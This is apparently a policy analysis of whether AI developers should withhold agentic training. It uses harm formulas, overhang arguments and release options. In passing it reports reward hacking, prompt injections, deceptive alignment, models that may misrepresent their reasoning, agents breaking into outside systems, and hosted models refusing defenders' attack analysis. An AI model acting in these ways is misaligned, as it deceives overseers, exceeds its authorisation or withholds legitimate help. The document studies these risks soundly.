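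The training used about 2,000 tasks in 349 simulated environments. Some tasks were harmful, some were harmless, and some contained prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in the request or in material the agent reads. The model attempted each task four times. GPT-4o compared the attempts in pairs and chose the safer and more appropriate one in each pair. Attempts that won more comparisons earned higher rewards.

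Comparing whole attempts helps because two agents can both end by refusing even though one has already opened a confidential file. A single grade can miss that difference. When Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with comparisons, it refused 87% of harmful tasks, but only 79% when they used single grades.

The compute was modest. Agarwal and colleagues used machines with four A100 GPUs but did not publish the total running time. Assuming one machine ran for a week at $3 per GPU-hour, it would cost about $2,000. GPT-4o would also have to make about 12,000 comparisons for each pass through the tasks, because four attempts at each task make six pairs. Plaut's simpler method took about 20 GPU-hours per run, including testing, or about $60 at the same price. Neither figure includes researchers' time or the cost of developing the tasks.

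The results varied by model. Training cut Qwen2.5-7B's harm score from 0.18 to 0.09 and the success rate of direct prompt injections from 55% to 42%, but it also lowered the completion rate on ordinary tasks from 90% to 84%. The same training cut Phi-4's refusal rate on harmless tasks from 43% to 19% but raised its harm score from 0.06 to 0.09. So a third party that applies a published recipe can't assume its agent will become safer.

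Safety training can also make an agent much less capable. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) describes training the small model Qwen3-4B with AgentAlign, a method that combines refusals of harmful requests with examples of harmless tool use. The model's success rate on a test of multi-turn tool use fell from 64% to 17%. AgentAlign's creators had reported little loss of usefulness, but they used an easier test. A company that saw its agent deteriorate this much would probably abandon the safety training.

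Better methods may avoid some of that loss. In *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment*, Yin, Li and Wang (2026) had a model propose repairs to its own failed attempts. Automatic checks then kept the repairs that were safe and useful and did not refuse too much. Their method reduced compliance with harmful requests by 82.6% compared with strong existing methods, while preserving useful behaviour.

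*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) points out that most such methods apply to agents whose tools have clearly defined actions. It is harder to judge whether a click on an arbitrary screen is safe. Agarwal and colleagues also limited their agents to 20 turns, so their costs are weak evidence of what it would take to keep an agent within its authorisation for ten hours.

A third party can afford basic safety-oriented agent training for short tasks and small models, but the evidence on how agent-builders behave gives little reason to assume that most will do it. The developer's safety training is probably much harder to replace for long-horizon agents.

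### How persistence affects the choice

A developer can combine the three ways of using its agent into a single estimate of reach, meaning the share of the possible safety benefit that users would actually receive:

Reach = w₁k₁ + w₂k₂ + w₃k₃

The subscripts stand for agents used as released, agents in a new scaffold, and agents trained further. Each w is the share of harm that would come from that group if the agent had no safety-oriented training, and each k is the share of the developer's safety gain that survives in that group. Weighting by use would be misleading, because the few people who deliberately remove safety training may do much of the harm.

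The figures in this example are invented:

| Form of release | Harm from each group (released / scaffold / trained further) | Safety gain surviving | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting access | 60% / 40% / 0% | 100% / 80% / – | 92% |
| Open weights | 20% / 30% / 50% | 100% / 80% / 10% | 49% |

The critics have a good case for releasing a safety-trained agent when reach is high and customers would otherwise turn to less careful suppliers. When reach is low, withholding the agent gives up much less protection than the critics claim. Low reach still doesn't justify withholding on its own, because people who would have removed the agent's restraints may be able to get similar skills elsewhere.

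Fine-tuning access falls between these two cases. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-flash became more dangerous after harmless training even though their weights were never public. The developer could repeat its safety training after each customer's fine-tuning. When Plaut trained models for helpfulness and then for safety, they ended up about as safe as models trained only for safety, but on average they kept only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gain. Repeating safety training this way would therefore undo much of what the customer had paid for, so the developer would need a method that preserves more of it.

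## Whether agents delayed now arrive faster later

Withholding agentic training may reduce the number of capable agents this year, but the reduction may not last. Developers could catch up quickly later, when the underlying models are stronger and mistakes do more harm.

People who worry about this speak of an overhang, a gap between what existing models could do with modest extra work and what people now use them to do. People were using the term by March 2023, when Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that GPT-4 had a "capability overhang", because neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of what it could do (quoted in Willison, 2023). A developer that withholds agentic training leaves such a gap on purpose.

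### Christiano's estimate

Paul Christiano's 2023 essay on sharing information about language models gives the clearest version of the worry that delaying agents now would make them improve faster later. Companies were then spending billions of dollars on larger models. He argued that if they spent only millions on turning those models into agents, small investments could later bring large gains. He called this neglected potential "dry tinder". Once agents became profitable, investment would surge and developers would quickly make all the easy improvements. Making some of those improvements earlier would leave fewer for later, so progress would then be slower.

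He guessed that if work on agents speeds up AI progress by one day now, it will slow later progress by half a day, though he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. He also guessed that a later day is worth about twice as much as a day now, because by then more people will be working on the risks, they will be able to study failures in systems like the ones that worry them, and governments will be able to respond to capabilities they can see.

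Let g be the part of the day that comes back and v the value of a later day compared with one now. Bringing agents forward by a day is then worth

−1 + g × v

His central guesses give −1 + 0.5 × 2, or zero. With v kept at 2, his range for g gives results from −1 to +0.8. So Christiano described himself as ambivalent. He tentatively guessed that better agent design was good on balance, but strongly discouraged anyone from speeding it up as a way to improve safety.

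### Reversing the sum

For a developer that withholds agentic training, the signs change and each day of delay is worth 1 − g × v. The table gives the result for several values, in days of present time:

| Part of the delay lost later (g) | Later day worth 1 | Later day worth 2 | Later day worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| 0.2 | +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | −1.0 |
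| 0.9 | +0.1 | −0.8 | −2.6 |

Agents arrive later in every row. Even when g is 0.9, a day of withholding delays them by a tenth of a day overall. Some values are negative because the world gains a whole day of preparation now but loses nine tenths of a day near the end, when preparation would achieve more.

Christiano's guesses don't apply directly to withholding agentic training. He was discussing shared information, such as test results for agents, and improvements to agent design. He later revised the essay to emphasise that he meant better scaffolding, not better ways to optimise agents end to end. Agentic training is end-to-end optimisation, because it trains the whole system on whether it completes the task. Christiano also supported sharing information mainly because he valued public understanding, and his "wild guess" was that this benefit was 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from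 faster progress. A developer that withholds agentic training could keep some of this benefit by training an agent internally and publishing what it can do.

The value of g for agents has probably fallen since 2023. Christiano pointed out in a footnote that g must average zero across all kinds of progress, because speeding everything up by a day makes powerful AI arrive exactly one day sooner. It is higher in neglected areas, because they can expand easily later, and lower in areas that already attract heavy investment. Agents were neglected in 2023, but developers now invest heavily in them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) describes a massive shift in how developers train leading models, away from relying mainly on pretraining. Dwarkesh Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* mentions a supply chain of companies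 that build reinforcement learning environments for the leading developers. Christiano thought g was above zero for software progress in general, so a value between 0 and 0.5 seems reasonable for agentic training today.

The change in v is harder to judge. Part of what counted as "later" in 2023 has already arrived. Anthropic searched its transcripts and built new monitors only after agents had broken into outside systems, which supports Christiano's view that people work harder on a risk once they can see it. If much of that extra effort has already begun, a future day may be worth less than twice as much as a day now. But Christiano expected the value of time for policy to double several more times, and a developer who agrees should use a higher v.

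### Scaffolds that people can read

Christiano also welcomed language-model agents because he thought they were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. In an agent like AutoGPT, the model pursues a goal by choosing steps that are written in ordinary language and that a person would probably approve. Nobody has to reduce the goal to a measurable score, so there is less opportunity for reward hacking. A good scaffold also lets a weaker model do the same work. Christiano thought this would reduce the risk of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while concealing other aims.

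Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He expected that the fastest route to agents would be more end-to-end reinforcement learning in complicated environments, which he considered among the worst ways for AI to develop if people wanted to align it. Christiano replied that end-to-end training would probably improve performance only marginally, and by less than training on human judgements of answers.

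Habryka was right that developers would build agents using reinforcement learning over whole tasks. They now rely on it heavily, and Cursor's results show that it can improve an agent a great deal. Christiano also thought that agents might reach human-level usefulness before serious reward hacking appeared. That now looks too optimistic, given how much trouble Cursor, Xiaomi and Anthropic have had with reward hacking.

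Christiano's prediction that agents trained this way would still write out steps people can read and use tools made for people held up better. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could solve about half of mathematics problems that take people about 3.5 minutes without writing out its reasoning. He also estimated that this length had been doubling every nine months. The model therefore still needed written reasoning for most longer problems, though such reasoning can be misleading even when people can read it.

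Withholding agentic training may have a benefit if it leads developers to get agency from scaffolds instead of fine-tuning, a distinction drawn in Cotton-Barratt's *On the future of language models* (2023). When developers fine-tune by selecting whichever version of a model completes tasks best, they may not understand what goals the model has acquired. A scaffold gives the model an explicit goal, asks for a plan and passes each part of the plan on as text, so people can read the plan and change the goal. Cotton-Barratt would use fine-tuning to make individual answers helpful and truthful, and rely on the scaffold for agency.

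If withholding leads third parties to use scaffolds instead of trained agents, their agents may be easier to inspect, although a plan that people can read may still be harmful. This benefit shrinks or disappears if third parties also train the model to complete tasks, because, as Cotton-Barratt warns, a model that acquired its goals through training may have an incentive to misrepresent its thoughts in the text the scaffold displays. Heavy automated tuning of a scaffold on one kind of task could also produce hidden goals.

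Scaffolds must also work well enough that third parties aren't tempted to train agents. Cotton-Barratt considered scaffolding a "pretty good substitute" for selecting agents by performance. METR's *Measuring the impact of post-training enhancements* (2024) gives reason to doubt this. METR ran versions of GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy tasks, including coding, repairing servers and answering difficult questions with web access. The base model completed 5% in a simple scaffold, even with an example of an agent at work in its prompt. The version OpenAI released in June 2023, after further training, completed 30% in much the same scaffold.

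METR then tried to improve the scaffold by adding tools for browsing and editing files, rewriting the prompts, and training another copy of the model to choose the best of eight proposed actions at every step. The success rate rose to 38%, a gain small enough to be due to chance. AutoGPT did noticeably worse than METR's simple scaffold with the same model, so a more elaborate scaffold can lower performance.

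The rise from 5% to 30% overstates what withholding agentic training would remove, because it includes the effect of instruction tuning, which the developer would still provide. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, and question answering and reasoning made up more than half the weight in its average. But if training also gives much larger gains than scaffolding on long-horizon tasks, third parties who want to compete with the best agents will have a strong reason to do that training themselves, and a readable scaffold would have been most valuable for those agents.

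### Whether the overhang has grown

Gabriel Alfour's *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* (2025) argues that companies create an overhang by moving to the next generation of models before they understand the current one. For instance, a company might promise to stop at a certain level of danger, then find that its existing models could already exceed that level with better prompts, scaffolds or fine-tuning.

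Greenblatt replied in a comment that the overhang had probably shrunk or stayed level since GPT-4. He thought reinforcement learning now brought out much more of a model's easily reached abilities, at least on the kinds of task used in training, though messier work with results that are hard to check might still lag. He also thought that spending vast sums on running a model might yield the abilities of models 6 to 12 months in the future, but that the expense made this somewhat impractical. Alfour answered that the overhang had grown in some respects and shrunk in others, and that people consistently underestimate it.

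Greenblatt's explanation is a problem for defenders of withholding, because if reinforcement learning narrowed the gap, a developer that leaves out agentic training widens it again for its own model. Another commenter took the rise of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, as evidence that earlier models had a "post-training overhang". Developers had concentrated on pretraining for years and then found large gains in a method they had used much less.

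Large gains from a neglected method fit Christiano's argument, but they don't show that progress as a whole sped up. *AI in 2025*, a review of the year's progress, finds that on the three measures its author distrusts least, progress in 2025 was as fast as in the whole preceding era of language models. The author doesn't think these numbers settle the matter. They also can't show how much of the earlier delay developers made up, because nobody knows how good agents would have become if serious work on them had begun sooner. Some of the gains may have been possible only because the underlying models had improved in the meantime.

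### One developer or all of them

When one of several equally capable developers withholds agentic training, it creates little overhang for the world as a whole. Its rivals keep investing in agents, and most of its customers can switch to those rivals, so there is hardly any delay for faster progress to undo later. The released model does have unused potential, and how quickly others can exploit it depends on the cost of replacing the withheld training. But a third party that exploits it is mostly catching up with agents already on sale.

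A developer that is well ahead of its rivals can leave a larger gap by withholding its agent. If that agent would have been five months ahead of the next best, withholding it could delay the most advanced agents by up to five months. The delay would stay constant, without a later rush, if everyone kept the same pace, but it would shrink if rivals used the revenue from their new customers to train faster. If the developer changed its mind and released the agent, or a third party trained the released model to the same standard, five months of progress could reach users at once. Organisations defending against misuse would then have less time to adapt than if the improvements had arrived gradually.

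The overhang would be largest if all the leading developers withheld agentic training. They could keep improving their base models and buying chips, while companies that build training environments would lose their best customers. Any developer that later resumed agentic training would start with a stronger model, which would probably make the training easier. In Christiano's terms, agents would be a neglected area again and g would rise. But building and checking environments would still take time, and developers could avoid much of the rush by resuming gradually under a common rule.

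The following values are invented, and the last column assumes that a later day is worth two days now:

| Who withholds | Delay now | Part lost later (g) | Value in present days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of several equal developers | 5 days | 0.1 | +4 |
| A developer well ahead of the rest | 150 days | 0.3 | +60 |
| All leading developers | 600 days | 0.6 | −120 |

The result for all leading developers is very sensitive to g. If they later lost only 0.4 of the delay, withholding would gain 120 present days instead of losing 120.

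## Estimating the net effect, with worked numbers

A developer can combine the leakage rate, the harm ratio and the effect of retraining by others to estimate whether withholding agentic training lowers or raises the expected harm from agents. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the values below are illustrative. The calculation is most useful for finding how far an estimate would have to move to change the decision.

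### Deriving the formula

Suppose the developer's agent would do 100 hours of work if released. One unit is the expected harm from one hour of the unmodified agent's work.

If the developer withholds agentic training, a share L of the 100 hours of work moves to agents that others have trained, and each hour that moves causes k units of harm on average. People do the rest of the work without an agent, or nobody does it. The total harm is 100 × L × k.

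If the developer releases the agent, a share m of the hours use versions that third parties have retrained, and each of those hours causes r units of harm. Each remaining hour causes one unit. The total harm is 100 × [(1 − m) + m × r].

Dividing both totals by 100 shows that withholding lowers expected harm when

L × k < (1 − m) + m × r

The break-even leakage rate, at which the two choices do equal harm, is therefore

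L* = [(1 − m) + m × r] / k

Ordinary chatbot use of the model causes about the same harm either way, so it cancels out. Harm from scaffolds built around a model that lacks agentic training doesn't cancel, and L doesn't include it. If a tenth of the original work continued through scaffolds at half a unit of harm per hour, the developer should add 0.05 to the left-hand side.

The harm ratio, k, must account for who uses the replacement agents as well as how those agents behave. Suppose malicious users account for 1% of the hours and half of the harm, and all of them find a replacement, while 30% of the other work moves. L is then about 0.31, and total harm falls to 0.65 of its original level. Dividing 0.65 by 0.31 gives a k of about 2.1, even though the replacement agents are no more dangerous than the developer's.

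Commey (2026) models this difference between users in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. The paper compares ways of restricting or releasing a finished model, so it doesn't address agentic training directly. In its illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers take 1.05 years on average to find an adequate substitute for a restricted model, and ordinary defenders take 1.43 years. If the chance of finding one stays constant over time, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders have a substitute after a year, a difference that a single leakage rate would leave out.

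### Five worked cases

| Situation | L | k | m | r | Harm if withheld | Harm if released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted agent, higher leakage | 0.3 | 5 | 0 | – | 1.5 | 1 |
| Hosted agent, lower leakage | 0.1 | 5 | 0 | – | 0.5 | 1 |
| Open-weight agent that others retrain | 0.3 | 5 | 0.4 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Hosted agent, weaker replacements | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | – | 0.6 | 1 |
| Hosted agent, leakage rising over a year | 0.1 → 0.5 | 5 | 0 | – | 0.5 → 2.5 | 1 |

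When a developer hosts an agent and offers only prompting access, nobody can retrain it, so m is zero. If replacement agents are five times as harmful per hour, the break-even leakage rate is 1/5, or 20%. At 30% leakage, withholding causes 1.5 times as much harm as releasing the agent, and at 10% it causes half as much. Critics and defenders of withholding could therefore agree on how careless third parties are and still reach opposite conclusions if they expect different leakage rates.

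If the agent's weights are open, some of the harm from releasing it comes from copies that others have retrained. If retrained copies account for 40% of the agent's use and are three times as harmful as the original, releasing it causes 0.6 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 units of harm. The break-even leakage rate then rises to 36%, so withholding does less harm than releasing at a leakage rate of 30%.

That result depends on how much of the developer's safety training survives. Suppose the retrained agent would be five times as harmful as the original if none of the safety training survived, and that a share s of the training's benefit survives. Then r = 5 − 4s, so an r of 3 means that half the benefit survives. In this example, withholding is no longer the better choice once s exceeds about 69%. At Plaut's average of 84%, r would be about 1.6 and releasing the agent would be better, while heavier retraining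 that left only 10% would raise r to 4.6 and make withholding better.

r can also exceed k. Someone who strips the restraints from a finished agent keeps the developer's skilled work, whereas someone who starts without agentic training may end up with a clumsier agent. If r were 8, the break-even leakage rate would be 76%.

If third-party agents are careless but can't do much, k might be 2. At 30% leakage, withholding then causes 0.6 units of harm, and it remains less harmful than release until leakage reaches 50%.

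Suppose leakage L rises evenly from 0.1 to 0.5 over twelve months while k stays at 5. After t months, leakage is 0.1 + t/30 and withholding causes 0.5 + t/6 units of harm a month. Releasing the agent would cause one unit a month, so withholding reduces total harm over t months by t/2 − t²/12 units.

| Months since release | Leakage | Monthly harm if withheld | Cumulative saving |
|---|---|---|---|
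| 0 | 10% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 20% | 1.0 | +0.75 |
| 6 | 30% | 1.5 | 0 |
| 9 | 40% | 2.0 | −2.25 |
| 12 | 50% | 2.5 | −6.00 |

Withholding the agent causes less harm each month than releasing it would until month 3, and more harm each month after that. By month 6, the added harm has cancelled out the earlier reduction. By the end of the year, withholding has led to 18 units of harm, compared with 12 if the agent had been released.

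If replacement agents start out weak, the saving lasts longer. When k rises evenly from 2 to 5 over the same year, the monthly advantage ends shortly before month 6 and the cumulative saving runs out between months 10 and 11. A developer that plans to withhold for a fixed period should forecast the product of L and k, because a rise in either can make the turning point come sooner.

### Which estimate matters most

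A 10% error in either L or k changes the harm from withholding by 10%. The other two estimates, r and m, matter less. In the open-weight case above, raising r by 10% increases the harm from releasing the agent by 6.7%, and raising m by 10% increases it by 4.4%.

But some of the estimates are more uncertain than others. The table below starts from that open-weight case, in which withholding causes 0.83 times as much harm as releasing the agent, and varies one estimate at a time. A ratio below 1 means that withholding causes less harm.

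| Estimate | Values tried | Harm if withheld ÷ harm if released |
|---|---|---|
| k | 0.5 to 16 | 0.08 to 2.67 |
| L | 0.1 to 0.8 | 0.28 to 2.22 |
| r | 1 to 10 | 1.50 to 0.33 |
| m | 0 to 0.8 | 1.50 to 0.58 |

The harm ratio changes the result most, by a factor of 32, because so little is known about it. Leakage changes the result by a factor of 8. Leakage can't exceed 100%, and tests of rival agents can narrow its range further. In all four rows, the result ranges from below 1 to above 1, so a plausible error in any one of these estimates could reverse the decision.

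Changing one number at a time can also mislead, because L and k have common causes. When agentic training is hard to replace, fewer people replace it and their agents are weaker, which lowers both L and k. But the people who persist may be those most determined to do harm, which would raise k. In a loose parallel from climate policy, the OECD's *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, covering 49 countries from 2000 to 2020, found that carbon taxes and emissions trading increased both the volume of imports and the carbon emitted in making them.

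The results of running thousands of input combinations still depend on the ranges someone chooses. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, and keeping the model under controlled access was the best policy in 18.3% of them. That share fell to 7.7% with narrower input ranges and rose to 32.3% with wider ones. Commey warns that these shares are not probabilities. A developer does better to state the break-even value, because people can then argue about whether the true value is likely to exceed it. In the open-weight case, withholding is better unless replacement agents are more than six times as harmful as the developer's own.

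### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts harm but not lost benefits, so it would favour withholding almost any useful product that people couldn't easily replace. In the low-leakage case, withholding halves the harm but also removes 90 of the 100 hours of agent use. If a unit of harm costs $1 and each lost hour would have been worth $2 more than the next-best way of doing the work, withholding prevents $50 of harm and loses $180 of benefit. It pays only if that extra value is less than about $0.56 an hour. In Commey's model, the benefits of wider access affect the choice of policy at least as much as how quickly attackers find substitutes.

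Withholding agentic training also means losing some protection against harm. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, its staff tried to analyse the intrusion with leading commercial models, which refused to process the real attack commands. According to Commey, the staff completed the analysis by running GLM-5.2 on their own machines over more than 17,000 recorded events. They were held up by hosted models' refusals rather than a lack of agentic training, but a defender without a capable agent would also struggle to analyse an attack.

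Publishing a model's weights without agentic training still has some benefits. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists independent audits, research on the model's internal workings, use on private data and adaptation to neglected languages. None of these strictly requires the developer to have trained the model as an agent. Z.ai co-wrote the framework and publishes open-weight models, so it has an interest in stressing these benefits.

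**Rare catastrophes.** Suppose an agent does 10 million hours of work a year and ordinary incidents cost $1 an hour, or $10 million in total. A 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster adds another $10 million in expected losses. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, it adds $100 million, ten times the cost of ordinary incidents. A few years without a disaster would be likely under either probability, so a harm ratio based on past incidents may miss most of the expected harm. The developer may also want to count irreversible losses more heavily. Commey does this by including a separate cost for publishing weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

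**Accumulation across releases.** The formula calculates marginal risk by comparing a release with what people could have used anyway. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed this approach for open models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. It avoids blaming developers for dangers that already exist, but each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that many small increases can add up to a level of risk that nobody would have accepted at the start. If ten successive releases each raise total harm by 5%, total harm ends up 63% higher.

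**Shared failures.** If 1,000 companies use one agent with a 1% yearly chance of a flaw affecting every copy, the expected number of companies affected is ten a year. The expected number is also ten if the companies split equally among ten agents, each with its own independent 1% chance, so the formula gives the same result for both. But with a single agent, all 1,000 companies have a 1% chance of failing together, which may do far more than ten times the damage of 100 failing.

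*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes how agents built on the same base model can fail on the same input at the same time, so using them to check each other gives false reassurance. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) cites a proof by Kleinberg and Raghavan that society can be worse off when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if it is the best one available, because its users make the same mistakes.

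It isn't clear which choice this favours. Withholding a popular agent might spread its users over several alternatives, or it might push most of them to one rival. A company that hosts an agent can fix a flaw for all its customers at once, but fixes to open-weight models work only if the people running the copies install them, as Tse and colleagues point out. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) are sceptical of some broader worries about everyone relying on one algorithm, and caution against applying conclusions from farming, where a single crop can fail everywhere.

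The formula includes the work that moves to rivals but leaves out any change in the agents they already have. Suppose those agents do 500 hours of work for every 100 hours at stake, and cause one unit of harm per hour. In the low-leakage case, withholding prevents 50 units of harm. If it also leads rivals to be less careful and their existing agents become 10% more harmful, those agents cause 50 more units, which cancels the benefit. If they become 10% less harmful instead, the benefit doubles to 100 units.

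Game theory does not firmly predict how rivals will respond. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies that each put half their computing power into research on more capable AI, with an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe. If one company nearly stops this research, the other two cut their share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. A rule that made all three nearly stop would lower it to 6%. If a company slows down only slightly, its rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on how valuable winning the race is. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms and finds that at intermediate levels of danger, racing and mutual restraint are both stable outcomes. These models are about the speed of research rather than agentic training, but they are a good reason to try both a positive and a negative effect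 on rivals in the estimate.

### Common errors

Critics of withholding can easily overstate the harm by assuming that everyone who leaves switches to a reckless developer. In the earlier invented example, 650 of 1,000 hours moved to other agents: 500 to leading rivals with a harm ratio of 1, 120 to agents with a ratio of 3, and 30 to agents with a ratio of 10. The harm is (500 × 1 + 120 × 3 + 30 × 10) / 1,000, or 1.16. Applying the ratio of 10 to all 650 hours gives 6.5, which makes a modest increase in harm look very large.

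Withholding prevents one unit of harm for each hour of work that people stop giving to agents. Each hour that moves to a worse agent adds that agent's harm ratio minus one. Hours that move to an equally careful rival do the same harm as before, so they drop out of the comparison. In this example, the worse agents add 510 units. The 250 hours without an agent and the 100 hours in scaffolds prevent at most 350, and that many only if the scaffolds do no harm.

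Another mistake is to infer the harm ratio from a company's published safety documents. An analyst who assigned a ratio of 5 to every agent-builder with little public safety information would put the break-even leakage rate for a hosted agent at 20%. If those agents were only twice as harmful, the correct rate would be 50%. An analyst could also set the ratio too low for a well-documented company, since the best-documented companies have had serious incidents too.

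People also tend to assume that if one developer doesn't supply agents, others will fully replace them, which sets L to 1. Withholding a hosted agent could then reduce harm only if the replacements were safer than the original, so anyone who assumes full replacement has decided the question before looking at the evidence.

The US Bureau of Land Management made the same assumption about coal, which the Tenth Circuit reviewed in *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017). The bureau had approved leases that would extend the life of two Wyoming mines, which together produced about a fifth of the country's coal. It reasoned that refusing the leases would not change carbon emissions, because other mines would supply the same amount. The court called this "perfect substitution" and found it irrational as well as unsupported. Losing that much coal could raise the price,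 and some power companies would then burn less of it. A government forecast that the bureau had relied on showed coal use 16% lower in 2030 if delivered coal cost 52% more.

The bureau had also written that the replacement coal would probably be more expensive and do more environmental damage. In the terms used here, it had argued that k was above 1 and assumed that L was 1. The Tenth Circuit objected that the bureau had offered no evidence for its value of L, on which its comparison depended. The court didn't estimate how much coal would be replaced, and it left the leases in place while the bureau redid its analysis.

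## Choosing what to release and checking the result

Besides releasing a finished agent or the same model without agentic training, a developer can restrict access to the weights, publish its safety work separately, or hold back only if its rivals do. These options address different premises of the displacement argument, which concern demand, supply, care and reach.

### Five options

| Option | Premise it answers | Main cost |
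|---|---|---|
| Withhold agentic training but publish the weights | Supply, if the training is hard to replace | Nobody can recall the weights |
| Withhold it and also restrict the weights and fine-tuning | Supply, more fully | Outsiders lose the benefits of open weights, and customers can still switch |
| Offer a safety-trained agent behind an interface | Care and reach | The developer itself puts a capable agent into use |
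| Publish safety data and methods without the capability training | Care | Others may ignore the methods or learn to defeat them |
| Withhold only if rivals do | Supply, by removing rival agents | Rivals have to agree, and someone has to check |

Publishing the weights without agentic training works best when the missing skills are for long tasks, since third parties can cheaply add skills for short ones. This option is also the hardest to undo. If others replace the training faster than expected, the developer can still release a safety-trained agent, but it can't take back the weights.

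Restricting the weights and fine-tuning keeps that decision open, and can reduce harm considerably even when it affects a small share of use. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 hours, replacement agents caused 1,160 units of harm, compared with 1,000 for the developer's own agent. Further-trained copies of the released model accounted for 30 of those hours but 300 of those units. If restricting the weights stopped these 30 hours, the total would fall to 860, and withholding would become the better choice. If the users moved to existing open-weight agents instead, the total would be 950, still slightly better than release. The restriction does not affect the 500 hours that moved to rivals, and it prevents outsiders from auditing the model fully or adapting it to private data.

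A restricted interface also limits what the model can do directly. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe agency as depending on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to a system), each a matter of degree. Leaving out agentic training mainly reduces goal-directedness. A customer who builds a scaffold restores the affordances, but if the model is hosted, the developer can at least see the traffic.

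Offering a safety-trained agent only through an interface answers the critics most directly, because the developer's training reaches every user and nobody outside can remove it. But the developer then has to maintain protections around the agent and takes on the risk of running it, and the incidents of 2026 showed that even careful companies can lose control of a capable agent. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists classifiers that block dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find weaknesses, and a continuing search for ways around the safeguards.

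These protections fail if someone steals the weights, because the thief then has a finished agent and can strip out its restraints. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, says he sees no plausible way to secure the weights against state-backed attackers within about two years without pausing development or slowing it about as much as a pause would. A developer worried about such attackers should therefore take some account of the open-weight figures for reach, even if it never publishes its weights.

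To try to make third parties more careful, a developer could release its tests for reward hacking, its harmful practice tasks, its monitoring software and the wording of its inoculation prompts, while keeping the environments that teach long-horizon skills. If replacement agents are five times as harmful as the developer's, and the builders who account for a share *a* of replacement use halve their agents' harm by adopting these methods, the average harm ratio is 5 × (1 − *a*/2). At 30% leakage, withholding a hosted agent leaves total harm unchanged when *a* is two thirds.

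That is a lot of adoption to expect, particularly from careless builders. Published recipes also work on only some models. A developer can't cleanly separate safety from capability either, because a model trained on recordings of an agent finishing a job within its limits also learns to do the job. Careful companies are more likely to adopt published methods. In its policy, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost, which would be much easier if the competitor published the method. This option is cheap enough to combine with any of the others.

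### Withholding only if rivals do

Suppose a developer believes that replacement agents are five times as harmful as its own. If it is the only one to withhold agentic training, half of the use moves to replacements, and the harm is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 times what its own agent would have caused. If all the leading developers withhold it, only 10% of the use moves, and the harm is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 times what its own agent would have caused. The developer would therefore like them all to withhold, but will release if it expects to be the only one withholding.

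Every other developer can make the same calculation. If each releases because the others would, together they cause twice as much harm as they would have by withholding. This can happen even if none of them is reckless.

The calculation's weak point is that each developer has to believe the agents its customers would switch to are five times as harmful as its own. If those agents mostly belong to other developers in the group, the developer with the most harmful agent must be mistaken. For a leading rival, a harm ratio near 1 is a more reasonable starting point, and with k at 1 and leakage at 50%, withholding alone halves the harm. A ratio of 5 could be right for every developer if their customers would switch to careless outsiders, but then an agreement among the leading developers might not reduce leakage to 10%.

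An agreement can lower harm without including everyone. With k at 5, it does so if leakage is below 20%. But a single holdout that picked up another 15% of the use would raise leakage from 10% to 25%, and harm to 1.25 times that of release. Some use would also leak to existing open-weight agents under any agreement, so 10% is optimistic for work those agents can already do.

An agreement's stability would depend on what the companies want. If they cared only about harm, they would need little more than assurance that the others were withholding, since a company that then released its agent would raise the harm from 0.5 to 1. If they also wanted revenue, the agreement would be less stable, because a company that releases while the others withhold can win their customers. In his interview with Wiblin, Bengio similarly blamed "prisoner's-dilemma-style problems" for companies and countries cutting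 corners on safety.

Karnofsky rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a model of current conditions. In that model, every player prefers joint restraint to a free-for-all but doesn't trust the others to hold back. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would see another company's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. If he is right, an offer to match their restraint won't persuade them, and only a government could make them hold back.

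### Anthropic's change of policy

In the most prominent case of a developer making its restraint depend on rivals, the restraint was pausing development, not leaving out agentic training. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. It defined AI Safety Levels, each a set of protections required before models reached a given level of ability. Anthropic described the policy as a commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections, which implied that it would pause if those protections weren't ready.

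Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that language. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this has not happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

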